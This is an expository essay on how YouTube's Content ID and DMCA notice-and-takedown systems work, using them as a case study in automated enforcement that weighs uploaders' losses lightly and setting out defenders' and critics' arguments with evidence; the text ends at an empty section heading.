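# Automated Copyright Enforcement as a Case Study in AI Objectives That Exclude Third Parties

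## How automated copyright enforcement works

Automated copyright enforcement uses software to find copies of protected works online and act against them. The software may redirect the advertising income that a copy earns, hide the copy, ask a website to remove it, or cut off the site that carries it. Owners of music, films and books turned to software because people upload too much to check by hand. YouTube alone takes in more than 500 hours of video every minute. Its enforcement system, Content ID, is one of the largest. It compares each upload with files that approved copyright owners have supplied, and when it finds a match, it applies the action the owner chose beforehand. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, or about 79 a second, up 14% from the year before, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a TorrentFreak news story based on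 YouTube's own figures.

An automated system's objective is what its operator builds and tunes it to achieve, including what the operator measures and pays for. Content ID, YouTube's copyright enforcement system, applies copyright owners' instructions to videos uploaded by other people. If the objective gives little weight to uploaders' losses, then uploaders are third parties to the system, and the people who control it may have little reason to care about errors that harm them. Whether uploaders are in that position is debatable, since YouTube depends on them for its videos. The same question arises whenever an AI system harms people who are not its operator's customers. Content ID has been in service since 2007 and has a longer public record to examine than most such systems.

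### The people and the money

A rights holder owns or administers the copyright in a work, and may be a record label, a film studio, a music publisher or someone who records songs at home. A claimant is whoever asserts a copyright through the system. The claimant is usually the rights holder, and many of the problems arise when they are different parties. The uploader posts the video, the platform hosts it, and the audience watches it or finds that it has been removed. Bystanders have no part in the dispute but can still be affected by it, such as the owner of a website that becomes unreachable because it shares a network address with a blocked one.

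Advertisers pay YouTube to run ads on videos. If nobody claims a video and its uploader belongs to the YouTube Partner Program, its scheme for sharing ad income, YouTube passes part of the money to the uploader. A copyright claimant can take over that income, though YouTube sometimes lets the two sides share it. YouTube keeps a share either way. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (Grosse Ruse-Khan, 2020), a legal study of who profits from such claims, cites earlier research that puts YouTube's share of the money from claimed videos at around 40 to 50%.

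Rights holders usually choose to collect advertising revenue from a video rather than have it removed. They did so for over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, TorrentFreak reports, and by December 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system. Viewers give their attention to the ads. Bystanders receive no money, and nobody consults them.

### Notice, removal, reply

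In the United States, the governing law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. Section 512 of the act creates "safe harbours", under which platforms that meet certain conditions owe no damages for their users' infringements. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists four types of online provider that can qualify. The most relevant here is the host, which stores material for its users.

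A host keeps its protection only if it doesn't know of the infringement, or acts quickly once it does. It must also receive no direct financial benefit from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control, and it must name an agent to receive complaints. The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, then sets out a fixed sequence of steps.

The process begins with a takedown notice. The rights holder, or someone acting for it, writes to the platform's agent, identifies the work and the offending material, gives contact details and signs. The sender must state a good-faith belief that neither the rights holder nor the law permits the use, and must also state that the notice is accurate. The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to have authority to act for the rights holder.

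The platform must then remove the material "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in hours or days, and promptly tell the uploader. It does not have to decide who is right. If it acts in good faith and follows the remaining steps, it is not liable to the uploader for removing the material, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

The uploader can respond with a counter-notification. This is also a signed statement, but its central claim, that the uploader believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, is made under penalty of perjury. Uploaders must give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform forwards the counter-notification to the claimant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless it first learns that the claimant has sued. A platform can therefore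 remove material within an hour on the basis of a notice alone, while an uploader who is in the right waits at least two weeks to have it restored. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in the notice or the counter-notification is liable for the resulting damage.

The platform must also have a policy of ending the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. YouTube does this through copyright strikes. Each valid removal request puts a strike on the uploader's channel, and several strikes can end the channel, which is why a takedown frightens uploaders more than the loss of a single video would.

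Grosse Ruse-Khan points out that safe harbours do not require upload filters and can even discourage platforms from looking for infringements. Congress expected shared technology to emerge, and section 512 requires platforms to accommodate "standard technical measures", but none exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* reports the Copyright Office's explanation that no measure has won broad consensus across the industries concerned. Platforms and rights holders built their own systems instead. European law has since gone further than American law. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains that a platform like YouTube escapes liability under European law if it makes best efforts to obtain licences, uses state-of-the-art filtering, responds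 quickly to notices and prevents re-uploads.

### Matching, mass notices and blocking

"Automated enforcement" covers three quite different kinds of machinery.

Content ID is a system of the first kind, matching. The platform compares uploads with a library of reference files, which are recordings and videos supplied by rights holders. This all happens within one company's service and under its rules, often before anyone has seen the video. Unlike a section 512 notice, a claim made automatically by Content ID requires no sworn statement from the claimant and does not lead to a strike.

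The second kind automates the notices. A rights holder, or more often a firm it hires, runs software that searches the web for suspicious links and sends takedown notices in bulk. Search engines receive many of these because section 512 has a parallel safe harbour for services that merely link to material. Fifteen years ago Google handled 250,000 takedown notices in a year. In 2025 its search engine processed more than five billion removal requests, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, which attributes most of the surge to one sender, Link-Busters. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (Van der Sar, December 2026) found that rights holders had reported another 3.4 billion addresses since early May, on top of 17.9 billion in all the years before. At those volumes, software has to do most of the sorting at Google's end too. The counter-notification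 procedure covers only material that a provider's own subscriber has stored with the provider, so a website owner whose page is removed from search results has no right under section 512 to get the link back.

Blocking is done by the companies that connect people to the internet. Because these providers carry traffic without storing it, section 512 shields them from liability but does not require them to act on takedown notices. PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §512*, a plain-language guide to the statute, explains that a judge may still order a provider to block specific infringing sites after weighing the burden, the likely effect and any less harmful alternative. The provider then refuses connections to the listed names or addresses. Blocking an address stops everything behind it for all of the provider's customers, whereas matching can single out forty seconds of one video.

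### Inside Content ID

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. A rights holder must get YouTube's approval to use Content ID before registering works. Each registered work becomes an "asset". YouTube's *Create an asset* lists four parts of an asset: the reference file, descriptive data such as title and artist, ownership information (where the rights holder owns the work, and how much of it), and the policy, which is the instruction for what to do with matches.

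Each song needs at least two assets because the law protects the composition and the recording separately. The composition is the notes a composer wrote, and a music publisher often controls it. The recording captures a particular performance and usually belongs to a record label. A sound-recording asset can therefore contain one or more shares in a composition, each with a different owner. A publisher with no recordings of its own registers a composition by identifying a recording of it and declaring ownership of the composition.

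YouTube computes a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary of the sound, from the reference file. Two copies of one recording produce nearly the same fingerprint, even if someone made one of them by holding a phone up to a loudspeaker. The method detects copies well. Google engineers published tests of a similar algorithm in 2007, and Arnórsson and colleagues infer from them a detection rate of about 90% for ten-second snippets of degraded audio and 99.7% for full tracks.

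Content ID then fingerprints the upload and searches the library. For music, it works in two stages, which Google employees described in a 2014 patent. The first stage, Audio ID, looks for a matching recording. If it finds none, the second stage, Melody ID, compares fingerprints calculated from the melody alone, so it can catch a cover version that shares no sound with the original. One upload can receive several claims at once, for example from Sony's record label for the recording and from the publisher Warner Chappell for the composition. A publisher that has linked its composition to a recording can also collect when that recording is matched, without making its own claim.

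YouTube and rights holders both choose how close a match must be. Some uploaders try to evade detection by shifting the pitch of the audio, mirroring the picture or putting a frame around it. YouTube says its matching has to keep adapting to these tactics without catching works that are merely similar. YouTube's *Best practices for references* explains that rights holders can set Content ID to claim a video only if the match exceeds a certain length or percentage, or only if the audio, the picture or both match. They can also choose to send doubtful matches to a person for review.

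After a match, YouTube applies the rights holder's policy, which can be to monetize the video (run ads on it and collect the income), track it (leave it up and gather viewing statistics) or block it. The policy can vary by country, so one video may carry ads in Canada and be unavailable in Germany. If the owners of a recording and its composition choose different policies, the most restrictive one applies, according to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*. For example, if a label chooses to monetize a video but the publisher chooses to block it, the video is blocked and the label earns nothing from it.

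YouTube applies the policy before a new video appears on the site. It also runs a "legacy scan", which checks older uploads against each newly registered work, starting with recent and popular videos. A video that has gone unclaimed for six years can be claimed the week somebody registers a new work.

People make very few of the copyright claims. In the second half of 2023, the system made 1,008,498,132 claims automatically, and rights holders made 3,723,117 by hand, about 0.37% of the total.

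### What the system computes and what YouTube takes on trust

The systems described so far determine only whether an upload resembles a reference file. A legitimate claim also depends on several other facts that a fingerprint does not contain.

| Fact | How Content ID gets it |
|---|---|
| Does the upload resemble the reference file? | Computes it |
| Does the claimant own the work? | The claimant declares it |
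| In which countries? | The claimant declares it |
| Has the copyright expired? | YouTube does not require a date |
| Does the law allow this particular use? | No field for it |

YouTube does some checking of ownership when a copyright holder applies to use Content ID. *Qualify for Content ID* tells applicants to give evidence of the material they control exclusively and to sign an agreement that they will use only that material as references. After approval, the system relies on what the partner enters. *Content eligible for Content ID* sets strict rules for this material. It bars recordings and compositions in the public domain (works that no longer have, or never had, a copyright owner) and anything a claimant has licensed non-exclusively. It also makes the claimant responsible for avoiding wrong results.

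Expiry is the oddest gap because it is in principle only a date, though that date can be hard to establish. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, a composition stays in copyright until 70 years after the composer's death, an American recording for 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, and a European recording generally for 70 years from publication. Older works follow other rules, and an early twentieth-century piece by a European composer can be out of copyright in the United States while still protected in the European Union. YouTube leaves it to rights holders to update the system when a work's copyright expires, and those who forget keep collecting revenue from it.

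YouTube does correct bad entries. It can disable a reference file and release every claim that came from it, require human review for certain categories of material, or expel a partner. It also shows partners where their ownership claims conflict. This works well when two rival owners both have accounts, but a work in the public domain has no owner to raise the conflict.

YouTube describes a case in which a news channel included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover in a reference file. Content ID correctly matched the footage wherever it appeared and, on the channel's behalf, claimed videos uploaded by other broadcasters, individual creators and NASA. YouTube warns that one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos.

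Formal takedowns rely on the same kind of trust. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a case that the news site 404 Media reported. Media Nov Records, a company that uploads large numbers of AI-generated videos to YouTube and sells a tool that files takedowns automatically, claimed in October 2026 to own Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed Shokin's video and gave the channel a strike. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email.

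### Who may use which tool

YouTube gives rights holders different tools according to how often people copy their work. The numbers of users below are TorrentFreak's, for 2025.

| Tool | Who may use it | Users in 2025 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Anyone with a YouTube account | 295,531 | Requests the removal of particular videos |
| Copyright Match Tool | Members of the Partner Program, and anyone who has made a valid removal request | 173,338 | Finds likely copies and leaves the decision to the owner |
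| Content ID | Approved owners of large, much-copied catalogues, and firms that act for others | 4,454 | Scans every upload, claims matches automatically, can collect the ad income |

The Copyright Match Tool uses Content ID's matching technology. It looks for copies of videos that members of the Partner Program were the first to upload. For everyone else, it looks for new copies of videos they have already had removed. It shows the owner each match, with the number of views and how much of the video is theirs. The owner can ignore the match, write to the uploader or request a removal, but can't take the ad income. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool* describes a version for companies that send many removal requests, which adds a search of public videos.

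Content ID is the only one of YouTube's copyright tools that lets rightsholders earn money from copies of their work. In 2025, 7,626 partners had access to it. The 4,454 who used it accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, an average of roughly 562,000 claims each. A musician or small label that doesn't qualify can hire a distributor or rights-management firm that has access, usually for a fee or a share of the income. YouTube says it restricts access because careless or dishonest users could do damage with such a powerful tool, and it finds far more abuse of its web form, which anyone can use, than of the restricted tools.

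### A Bach suite, from upload to claim

Suppose an amateur cellist records herself playing Bach's first cello suite and uploads the video. Bach died in 1750, so nobody owns the composition. She owns the recording. A copyright claim on the video by anyone else would therefore be wrong.

Before the video goes public, Content ID fingerprints the sound and looks for a matching recording in its library, which probably holds many commercial recordings of this suite. None of them is hers, so the correct result is "no match". But they have the same notes on the same instrument at a similar speed, and her playing may be close enough to one of them to trigger a claim. This would be a matching error, in which the system identifies the wrong work. YouTube would then email her to say that her video contains a famous cellist's album.

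Suppose the system avoids that mistake and goes on to check the melody. Some years ago, a music publisher delivered an album of Bach and declared that it owned the compositions worldwide, perhaps because someone filled in a spreadsheet carelessly. Melody ID correctly finds that the cellist's video contains the tune of the suite, but the system then makes a claim for a publisher that has no right to the work. This is an enforcement error. The term also covers cases where the system fails to act for a real owner, for instance because the owner's music was never in the library.

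YouTube then applies the publisher's policy. If the policy is to monetize in most countries and block in Germany, American viewers see ads whose revenue goes to the publisher, and German viewers cannot watch the video. The email names the claimant. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* lists the cellist's options, which are to leave the claim alone, to cut, mute or replace the music, to share the revenue where the scheme allows it, or to dispute the claim. Muting the music would leave eighteen minutes of her playing without sound. Her channel gets no strike because this is a claim, not a takedown. If the publisher had used the web form and YouTube had accepted the request, YouTube would have removed the video everywhere and given her channel a strike.

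The effect of a claim can depend on the video's format. If she had filmed only the prelude, which lasts about two and a half minutes, and held her phone upright, YouTube would have classed the video as a Short. YouTube blocks any Short between one and three minutes long that has an active claim, even if the claimant asked only for the ad revenue.

Either mistake would make the claim on her video a false positive, which is a claim against lawful material or its removal. False positives can also occur when every entry in the system's database is correct. Suppose the cellist instead makes a teaching video and plays twenty seconds of a modern recording, still in copyright, to criticise the bowing. Content ID identifies the recording correctly, and the label that claims it is the rightful owner. Her use may still be lawful under fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.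 Fair use often covers criticism, commentary, teaching and news reporting, but YouTube's *Rules and policies* stresses that each case is different and that other countries have different rules. Many of those countries list specific exceptions, such as parody and quotation.

Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID by uploading music whose legal status they had already established, and they measured the two kinds of error separately. Matching accuracy is the probability that a claim names the right work, so works the system misses don't affect it. Enforcement accuracy measures whether the system, having found the right work, correctly treats it as protected or free. The test leaves out fair use, so a claim on the cellist's teaching video would count as a success.

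## The case that the system works

Defenders of Content ID accept that it makes mistakes like those on the cellist's video, but argue that such mistakes are rare. They say the realistic alternative, in which rights holders search for copies by hand and send a legal notice about each one, is worse for nearly everybody.

Much of this defence comes from a hearing on online piracy that a US Senate subcommittee held in December 2020. Oyama (2020), one of YouTube's policy directors, presented the company's case in *Written Testimony of Katherine Oyama*. Witnesses for the copyright industries thought the DMCA let platforms do too little, and several of them held up Content ID as the kind of tool that other platforms should have. Kupferschmid (2020), in *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid*, spoke for the Copyright Alliance, which represents more than 13,000 organisations, and told senators that the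 copyright community "relies heavily" on many of these technologies. This praise deserves some weight because it came from critics of the platforms, although the system also pays them.

### What YouTube says the system is for

YouTube has described Content ID's purpose in two ways. Diab (2026), who handles YouTube's business with the recorded-music industry, wrote on 4 December in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company built Content ID "to put artists in charge of their music on YouTube". The post announced a tool that finds AI imitations of a singer's voice and lets the singer ask for their removal. According to the post, Content ID turned one of the industry's biggest worries into a new way to get paid.

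Five years earlier, YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) described an ecosystem that "balances the needs of creators, rightsholders, and viewers". If the purpose is balance, an uploader's loss from a false claim counts against the claimant's gain, whereas it is a side effect if the purpose is to give artists control. Both statements are public relations for different audiences, and neither reveals how YouTube tunes the matching.

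### More than people could check

Becker (2020), a songwriter and the president of AdRev, a company that makes Content ID claims for rights holders, told the hearing that watching everything people upload to YouTube would take 90,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Each of them would have to recognise any song in the library. Text searches don't help much, because someone who uses a song in a wedding video rarely names it. Using Content ID and its own software, AdRev had found more than 200 million videos that used its clients' works without a licence. Its typical client had 12,455 such uses on YouTube alone.

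Twitter was the hearing's example of a platform without such a system. In *Statement of Mitch Glazier*, Glazier (2020) testified for the RIAA, the American record labels' trade association, that it had sent Twitter notices for nearly 9,000 copies of a single recording in ten months, but the track kept reappearing. IPWatchdog's *‘We Want Action’* (2020) quotes his figure of more than 3 million infringements reported to Twitter in two years. In *Questions for the Record*, Glazier (2021) later proposed as a general rule that platforms should deal with infringement at least as fast, and on as large a scale, as they take in content and show it to users.

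In *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021*, the lawyer Nordemann (2022) argues from YouTube's own figures that nobody could check by hand even a substantial share of 722 million claims in six months. On this view, large platforms cannot avoid automation, and the open question is how to limit it.

This argument is very strong for finding copies but weaker for acting on them without review. Becker thinks a competent reviewer can clear a valid fair-use dispute in under a minute. At a minute each, checking every claim made in 2025 would occupy about 21,000 full-time staff. That is an enormous payroll, but people could do the work, and they would not need to review every claim. The law can also keep material online while a claim is in doubt. Nordemann cites Germany, where some short borrowings, such as 15 seconds of a song within a longer mix, stay up unless the rights holder wins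 a complaint.

### Few objections, and a disputed study

Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of Content ID claims in 2025. The rate was nearly identical in 2021, and Nordemann concludes from that earlier figure that unjustified claims by qualified rights holders are exceptional. Nordemann argues that people believe otherwise because stories like the one about NASA's Mars footage are easy to remember, but concedes that some wronged uploaders never complain and that YouTube is not neutral about which figures it publishes.

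AdRev's staff review thousands of disputes a week, and Becker estimates that about 30% are legitimate and the rest wrongly assert fair use, a licence or the public domain. Oyama reported that, across all claimants on YouTube, uploaders won over 55% of disputes in the first half of 2020. Both figures can be right, because YouTube counts a dispute as won by the uploader when the claimant doesn't respond, and AdRev was judging objections to its own claims.

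Defenders of the system also dispute the evidence against it. The best-known study of faulty notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), led to headlines that almost 30% of takedown requests were problematic. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices came from a database filled mostly with notices sent to Google. The study itself had warned against extending its results to all notices. The critique adds that Google helped to fund the work, that the researchers interviewed nobody targeted by a notice, and that they took too broad a view of fair use by counting mashups and remixes as factors in favour of it. It also objects that they examined 1,826 notices, not the 108 million that newspapers reported.

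The complaint about sample size is weak. A simple random sample of that size can measure a 30% share to within about two percentage points, and the critique grants that there is nothing wrong with sampling. The objection about Google is serious, however. Takedown notices sent to a search engine are different from Content ID claims, so a high error rate among those notices cannot show that Content ID is often wrong. But discrediting the study would not show that Content ID is usually right.

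### Payment in place of removal

Unlike the notice system, Content ID lets rights holders earn money from unlicensed copies. TorrentFreak reports that they chose this option for over 90% of claims in 2025. In music, the share was already above 95% in 2020, according to Oyama.

YouTube had paid rights holders more than $5.5 billion in advertising revenue from claimed videos by December 2020, more than $9 billion by December 2022 and more than $12 billion by December 2024. The increase over the last two years was roughly $1.5 billion a year. For comparison, Google's *Music on YouTube* reports that YouTube paid the music industry over $8 billion from all sources in the year to June 2025. Some of the Content ID money reaches people without a label. Becker told senators that AdRev had independent clients who grossed over $200,000 a year from the copies it found, but did not say how many.

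Defenders say uploaders gain as well. A fan who wants to put a hit song behind a home video needs permission from the owners of both the composition and the recording, who have little reason to negotiate over a video that might earn a few cents. Content ID works as a kind of permission after the fact. The fan posts the video, the owners collect the ad income, and people can watch it. The fan gets no strike and, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, sometimes gets a share of the revenue.

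Oyama's example was Billie Eilish's "Bad Guy". Fans uploaded thousands of covers, which, according to YouTube, helped push the song into the top charts in more than 50 markets. The song's rights holders earned money from covers uploaded in over 140 countries, and YouTube made a promotional video from 15,000 of them. If the rights holders had removed every cover, fans would have lost their videos and the rights holders would have lost that income.

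This is probably the defenders' best argument, because the uploader gets permission that copyright law alone would not provide. But the claimant can withdraw that permission by asking for the video's removal at any time, according to YouTube's transparency report. Not every claim leaves the video up, either. The remaining tenth or so, which could be as many as 250 million claims in 2025, either blocked a video or only tracked it. The argument also doesn't apply to people whose videos were already lawful. The cellist playing Bach needed nobody's permission, so she only loses when a claim leaves her video up and takes its ad income.

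### Why most people can't use it

YouTube says its restrictions on Content ID protect uploaders, and points to abuse of its open web form. YouTube's reviewers classed 6.17% of web-form removal requests in the second half of 2023 as abuse, meaning that the sender probably made a false claim of ownership on purpose. The rate was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool and 0.00% for the Enterprise Webform, a version for approved companies that send many requests. Some abusers impersonate a celebrity or a large company. Others want to remove criticism or a competitor's videos, and "backdaters" pretend they made somebody else's video first. Oyama also told senators about a man YouTube sued for sending false notices and threatening creators with strikes to extort money from them.

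These figures support the claim that open tools attract more abuse. They are weaker evidence about Content ID itself, because they compare removal tools with one another and the report gives no abuse rate for Content ID claims. They also count only deliberate deceit. The news channel's claim on NASA's footage was a mistake by an approved partner, which YouTube would class as invalid rather than abusive.

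The industry witnesses disagreed with YouTube on this point. Becker and Kupferschmid wanted small rights holders to have access to tools like Content ID, and Becker objected to platforms being able to "pick winners and losers". Oyama replied in *Questions for the Record* that Content ID takes a lot of work to run properly, and referred smaller rights holders to the firms that already have access.

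### Whether uploaders are third parties

Defenders argue that uploaders are not third parties, because they are YouTube's users and many are its business partners. By 2020 millions of channels in more than 90 countries shared in advertising income, and the number earning at least five figures a year had grown by over 40% in a year. YouTube paid more than $70 billion to creators, artists and media companies in the three years before January 2024, of which Content ID accounted for perhaps $5 billion, based on the cumulative totals above. YouTube depends on uploaders because without their videos it would have far less to sell advertising on. It also boasts that its "creative ecosystem" contributed over $60 billion to American GDP in 2025, based on research by Oxford Economics.

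Some uploaders are also copyright holders, since anyone who films an original video owns its copyright. By the end of 2023, more than 3 million channels could use the Copyright Match Tool. Oyama told senators that YouTube weighs the burdens of disputes on both claimants and uploaders, and that it has changed the dispute process in response to concerns from both.

In the same written answers, Oyama admitted that no matching technology is 100% accurate, that false positives cannot be eliminated completely, and that no existing matching system can apply the American fair-use test. Becker had told the subcommittee that Content ID allows fair uses to be identified, but was counting on human reviewers to help.

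YouTube depends on uploaders, so it has a good reason to keep them content as a group, but much less reason to prevent a wrongful claim against one small channel, whose owner could leave without any visible effect on the business. Viewers are in a weaker position still, and the argument doesn't apply to bystanders, who have no relationship with the company.

The industry has mixed views on who should set the rules. Kupferschmid wanted all relevant stakeholders to have a voice in voluntary agreements between platforms and copyright owners, but would limit the negotiations to parties with obligations under the agreements, which would ordinarily exclude uploaders. Glazier, asked how to include everyone, answered that platforms should lead in finding solutions that consider "all of the relevant constituencies".

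### Which claims evidence can test

Most of the defence consists of factual claims, though some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| People could not do the work | Arithmetic settles this for finding copies. For reviewing claims, the test is what it would cost to check the doubtful ones. |
| Wrong claims are rare | Comparing a sample of claims with the real legal status of the videos |
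| Approved claimants make fewer mistakes | Rates of careless and deliberate error for Content ID as well as for the web form |
| Uploaders come out ahead | What rights holders do about similar videos where no such system exists, and how much income lawful uploaders lose |
| YouTube looks after uploaders because it needs them | Whether it changes the rules when they lose out, including for small channels |

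The fourth claim is the hardest to test because it depends on what rights holders would have done without Content ID. They might have removed the wedding videos or never noticed them. Twitter is an imperfect comparison, since its users and their videos differ from YouTube's.

YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023 gives the total advertising revenue that claims have earned for rights holders, but not the income that uploaders lost to claims that turned out to be wrong. This omission helps show whether the system's objective includes uploaders' losses, because an objective includes what the operator measures. Evidence cannot determine how much income a lawful uploader should have to lose so that a songwriter gets paid.

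## The case that lawful uploaders and small owners lose

Digital-rights groups and some legal scholars object that Content ID claims videos that break no law. Independent musicians and other small rights holders, who rarely agree with those critics about copyright, object that the system works well for large companies but that YouTube won't let small owners use it.

### Claims on lawful videos

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made the uploaders' case in a 2020 white paper that drew on interviews with three well-known critics who post videos on YouTube. Communia, a European association that campaigns for the public domain, shares the complaint.

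EFF starts from the difference between fair use and matching. Fair use has no fixed limit on how much a person may copy, and it lets a critic quote a work even if the review ruins its sales. Content ID only detects that part of a video matches part of a reference file. A critic who plays part of a song to explain what is wrong with it can therefore lose the video's ad income to the label that released the song. EFF calls this absurd because the label could never have won that money in court.

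Todd Nathanson, who reviews hit songs as "Todd in the Shadows", told EFF that every one of his videos gets a claim and that he lets the labels take the money. He can afford to because fans pay him directly through Patreon. A new reviewer with no following wouldn't have that income, and EFF thinks this is why YouTube has so few music critics. That may be right, but interviews with critics who stayed on YouTube aren't enough to establish it.

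Uploaders also edit their videos to avoid Content ID claims. Harry Brewis, known as "hbomberguy", made a two-and-a-half-hour review of the animated series *RWBY* and tested it on YouTube in 20-minute pieces, all of which passed. The full video then drew one or two claims, and whenever he cut the claimed clips, new claims appeared. The series' owner had set Content ID to block every match. Brewis then spent another week and a half checking by hand that no clip ran longer than five seconds, and he paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess the clips. Nathanson understands fair use as a legal rule but said that in practice it has "absolutely no effect on what I do".

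Uploaders told EFF that they try to keep clips under seven seconds, or ten at most. Grosse Ruse-Khan found signs that the default minimum length for a match was around 30 seconds, which rights holders could lower. If so, some uploaders may be shortening their clips more than the filter requires, as much because YouTube keeps the threshold secret as because of the matching itself.

EFF's evidence shows how the harm happens but gives little indication of how often. EFF is a campaigning group, its three main witnesses each had more than 300,000 subscribers, and no court ruled that their videos were fair use. The paper also cites an estimate by WatchMojo, one of the largest YouTube channels, that about $2 billion in advertising money went to rights holders instead of uploaders over six years. That is more than a third of what YouTube had paid out through Content ID by December 2020. But WatchMojo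 has an interest in the answer, and the figure as EFF reports it doesn't separate lawful videos from infringing ones.

### Losing the income but keeping the video

Grosse Ruse-Khan argues that uploaders can lose income even when YouTube leaves their videos up, which defenders of Content ID stress it usually does. A claimant has no right to any income from a lawful video, and if part of a video infringes, the claimant is probably owed some of the income but not obviously all of it.

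If a 15-minute video has one minute of a recorded song in the background, a claim can send the uploader's whole share of the ad income to the song's owner, even though the uploader made the other fourteen minutes. Measured by length, the song's share would be about 7%. Length is a crude measure, since a famous chorus may be the reason people watch, but giving the owner everything makes sense only if the rest of the video is worth nothing. Grosse Ruse-Khan suggests that this is unjust enrichment, a gain at someone else's expense without legal justification. YouTube makes an exception for eligible cover versions, and has admitted that it is "clearly not ideal" for an owner to collect all of the revenue because of a few seconds.

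Grosse Ruse-Khan argues that running ads on an uploader's video for someone else's benefit may itself infringe copyright, because the uploader usually owns the recording. The argument depends on whether the broad licence in a platform's terms of service is valid. A Paris court struck down Twitter's licence in 2018, but a federal court in California has accepted YouTube's as a defence. The argument therefore looks weaker in the United States.

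European law has a gap here too. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive says that platforms' cooperation with rights holders must not make lawful uploads unavailable, and it promises human review of decisions to block or remove them. These protections don't cover a parody that stays online while a label collects its ad income, because the parody is still available. Grosse Ruse-Khan hoped that national laws would cover diverted income as well. He also wanted claimants to make a basic case for infringement once an uploader objects, and suggested that anyone who enforces automatically should pay for the damage if a court later finds no infringement.

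The critics doubt that leaving YouTube is realistic, contrary to the argument that uploaders accepted its terms and are free to leave. Lindsay Ellis, a film critic with over a million subscribers, told EFF that she had no choice of platforms, even though she estimated that she earned five times as much from Patreon as from YouTube. She needs YouTube to reach the people who pay her elsewhere. EFF made the same point about uploaders in general in its response to YouTube's first transparency report, and added that they lack the time and money to lobby for changes.

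*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) describes two ways creators can change a platform, leaving and complaining. If they can't leave, YouTube can keep them without treating them well, so its dependence on them protects them less than YouTube's defenders suppose.

### Owners without the tool

Small rights holders have nearly the opposite grievance. In 2020 the composer Maria Schneider sued YouTube on behalf of "ordinary" copyright owners. *YouTube Hit with Class Action Over Rampant Copyright Infringement*, an article on ClassAction.org, quotes her complaint that YouTube had created a "two-tiered system" in which it protected owners rich enough to sue and left the rest "out in the cold".

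Owners without Content ID had to search YouTube by hand and send a notice about each copy, and the same person or someone else could then upload the work again. Schneider also objected that Content ID shields people who infringe repeatedly. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Class Action* explains that YouTube handled 98% of copyright issues through Content ID, whose claims carry no strikes, so most infringers never came closer to losing their accounts. Defenders of Content ID present the lack of strikes as a kindness to fans.

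The lawsuit went badly for Schneider. Her first co-plaintiff, a film-rights company called Pirate Monitor, dropped its claims after YouTube accused it of uploading videos itself and then sending takedown notices against them. Two other companies joined in its place. YouTube argued that it had a licence for Schneider's music through a publisher connected to her management company, and produced records of royalties it had paid her. She said nobody had told her about the licence. The judge left that dispute to a jury but threw out many of her individual claims, some because she had sued too late and others because she or people acting for her had uploaded the works.

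In its *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California then refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other owners. They had proposed to prove ownership with takedown notices that YouTube had accepted, but the judge held that a takedown shows only that somebody has alleged infringement. The copyright owners' lawsuit also produced some of the better evidence for the uploaders' complaint. YouTube mostly uses software to check that a notice is complete, and does not decide who owns the work or whether the use is lawful. One of its managers estimated that the review team consulted lawyers about fair use 50 to 100 times a month. At the time, YouTube was receiving about two million removal requests through its web form every six months, which works out to at most one consultation for every 3,300 requests.

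An appeals court declined to hear the plaintiffs' challenge, and on 11 June 2023, the day before the trial, they permanently dropped the case. Each side paid its own costs. Cooke (2023), in *Long-running YouTube Content ID lawsuit collapses following class action decision*, regretted that legitimate concerns about independent creators never got real consideration in court. Goldman (2023), in *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners’ Demands for Content ID Access*, found it hard to believe that the judge hadn't thrown the case out immediately. The legal claim was weak, since the safe harbour doesn't require a platform to build a filter for anyone, but the outcome doesn't show that small owners are well protected.

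The U.S. Copyright Office's 2020 study of section 512 further supported their complaint. Drawing on tens of thousands of written responses, the Office concluded that the balance Congress intended had "tilted askew". Rights holders had told the Office that individual creators could not make meaningful use of the notice system and that removed material kept coming back. The Office warned that voluntary measures are no substitute for balanced legislation, and conceded that much of the relevant data is privately held. Even so, it mostly recommended clarifying the statute, according to Authors Alliance's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Section 512* (2020).

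The Office's summary describes a balance between online services and creators that does not include users. CCIA (2020), a trade association for technology companies, told Congress that the study had largely overlooked users' interests, and quoted a statement Congress made when the law was passed that named "information users" as a third group. CCIA has its own reasons to oppose stricter rules for platforms, but the summary's wording supports its criticism. User groups had also told the Office that the law does too little for people whose material is removed by mistake.

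### Pirated films that got through

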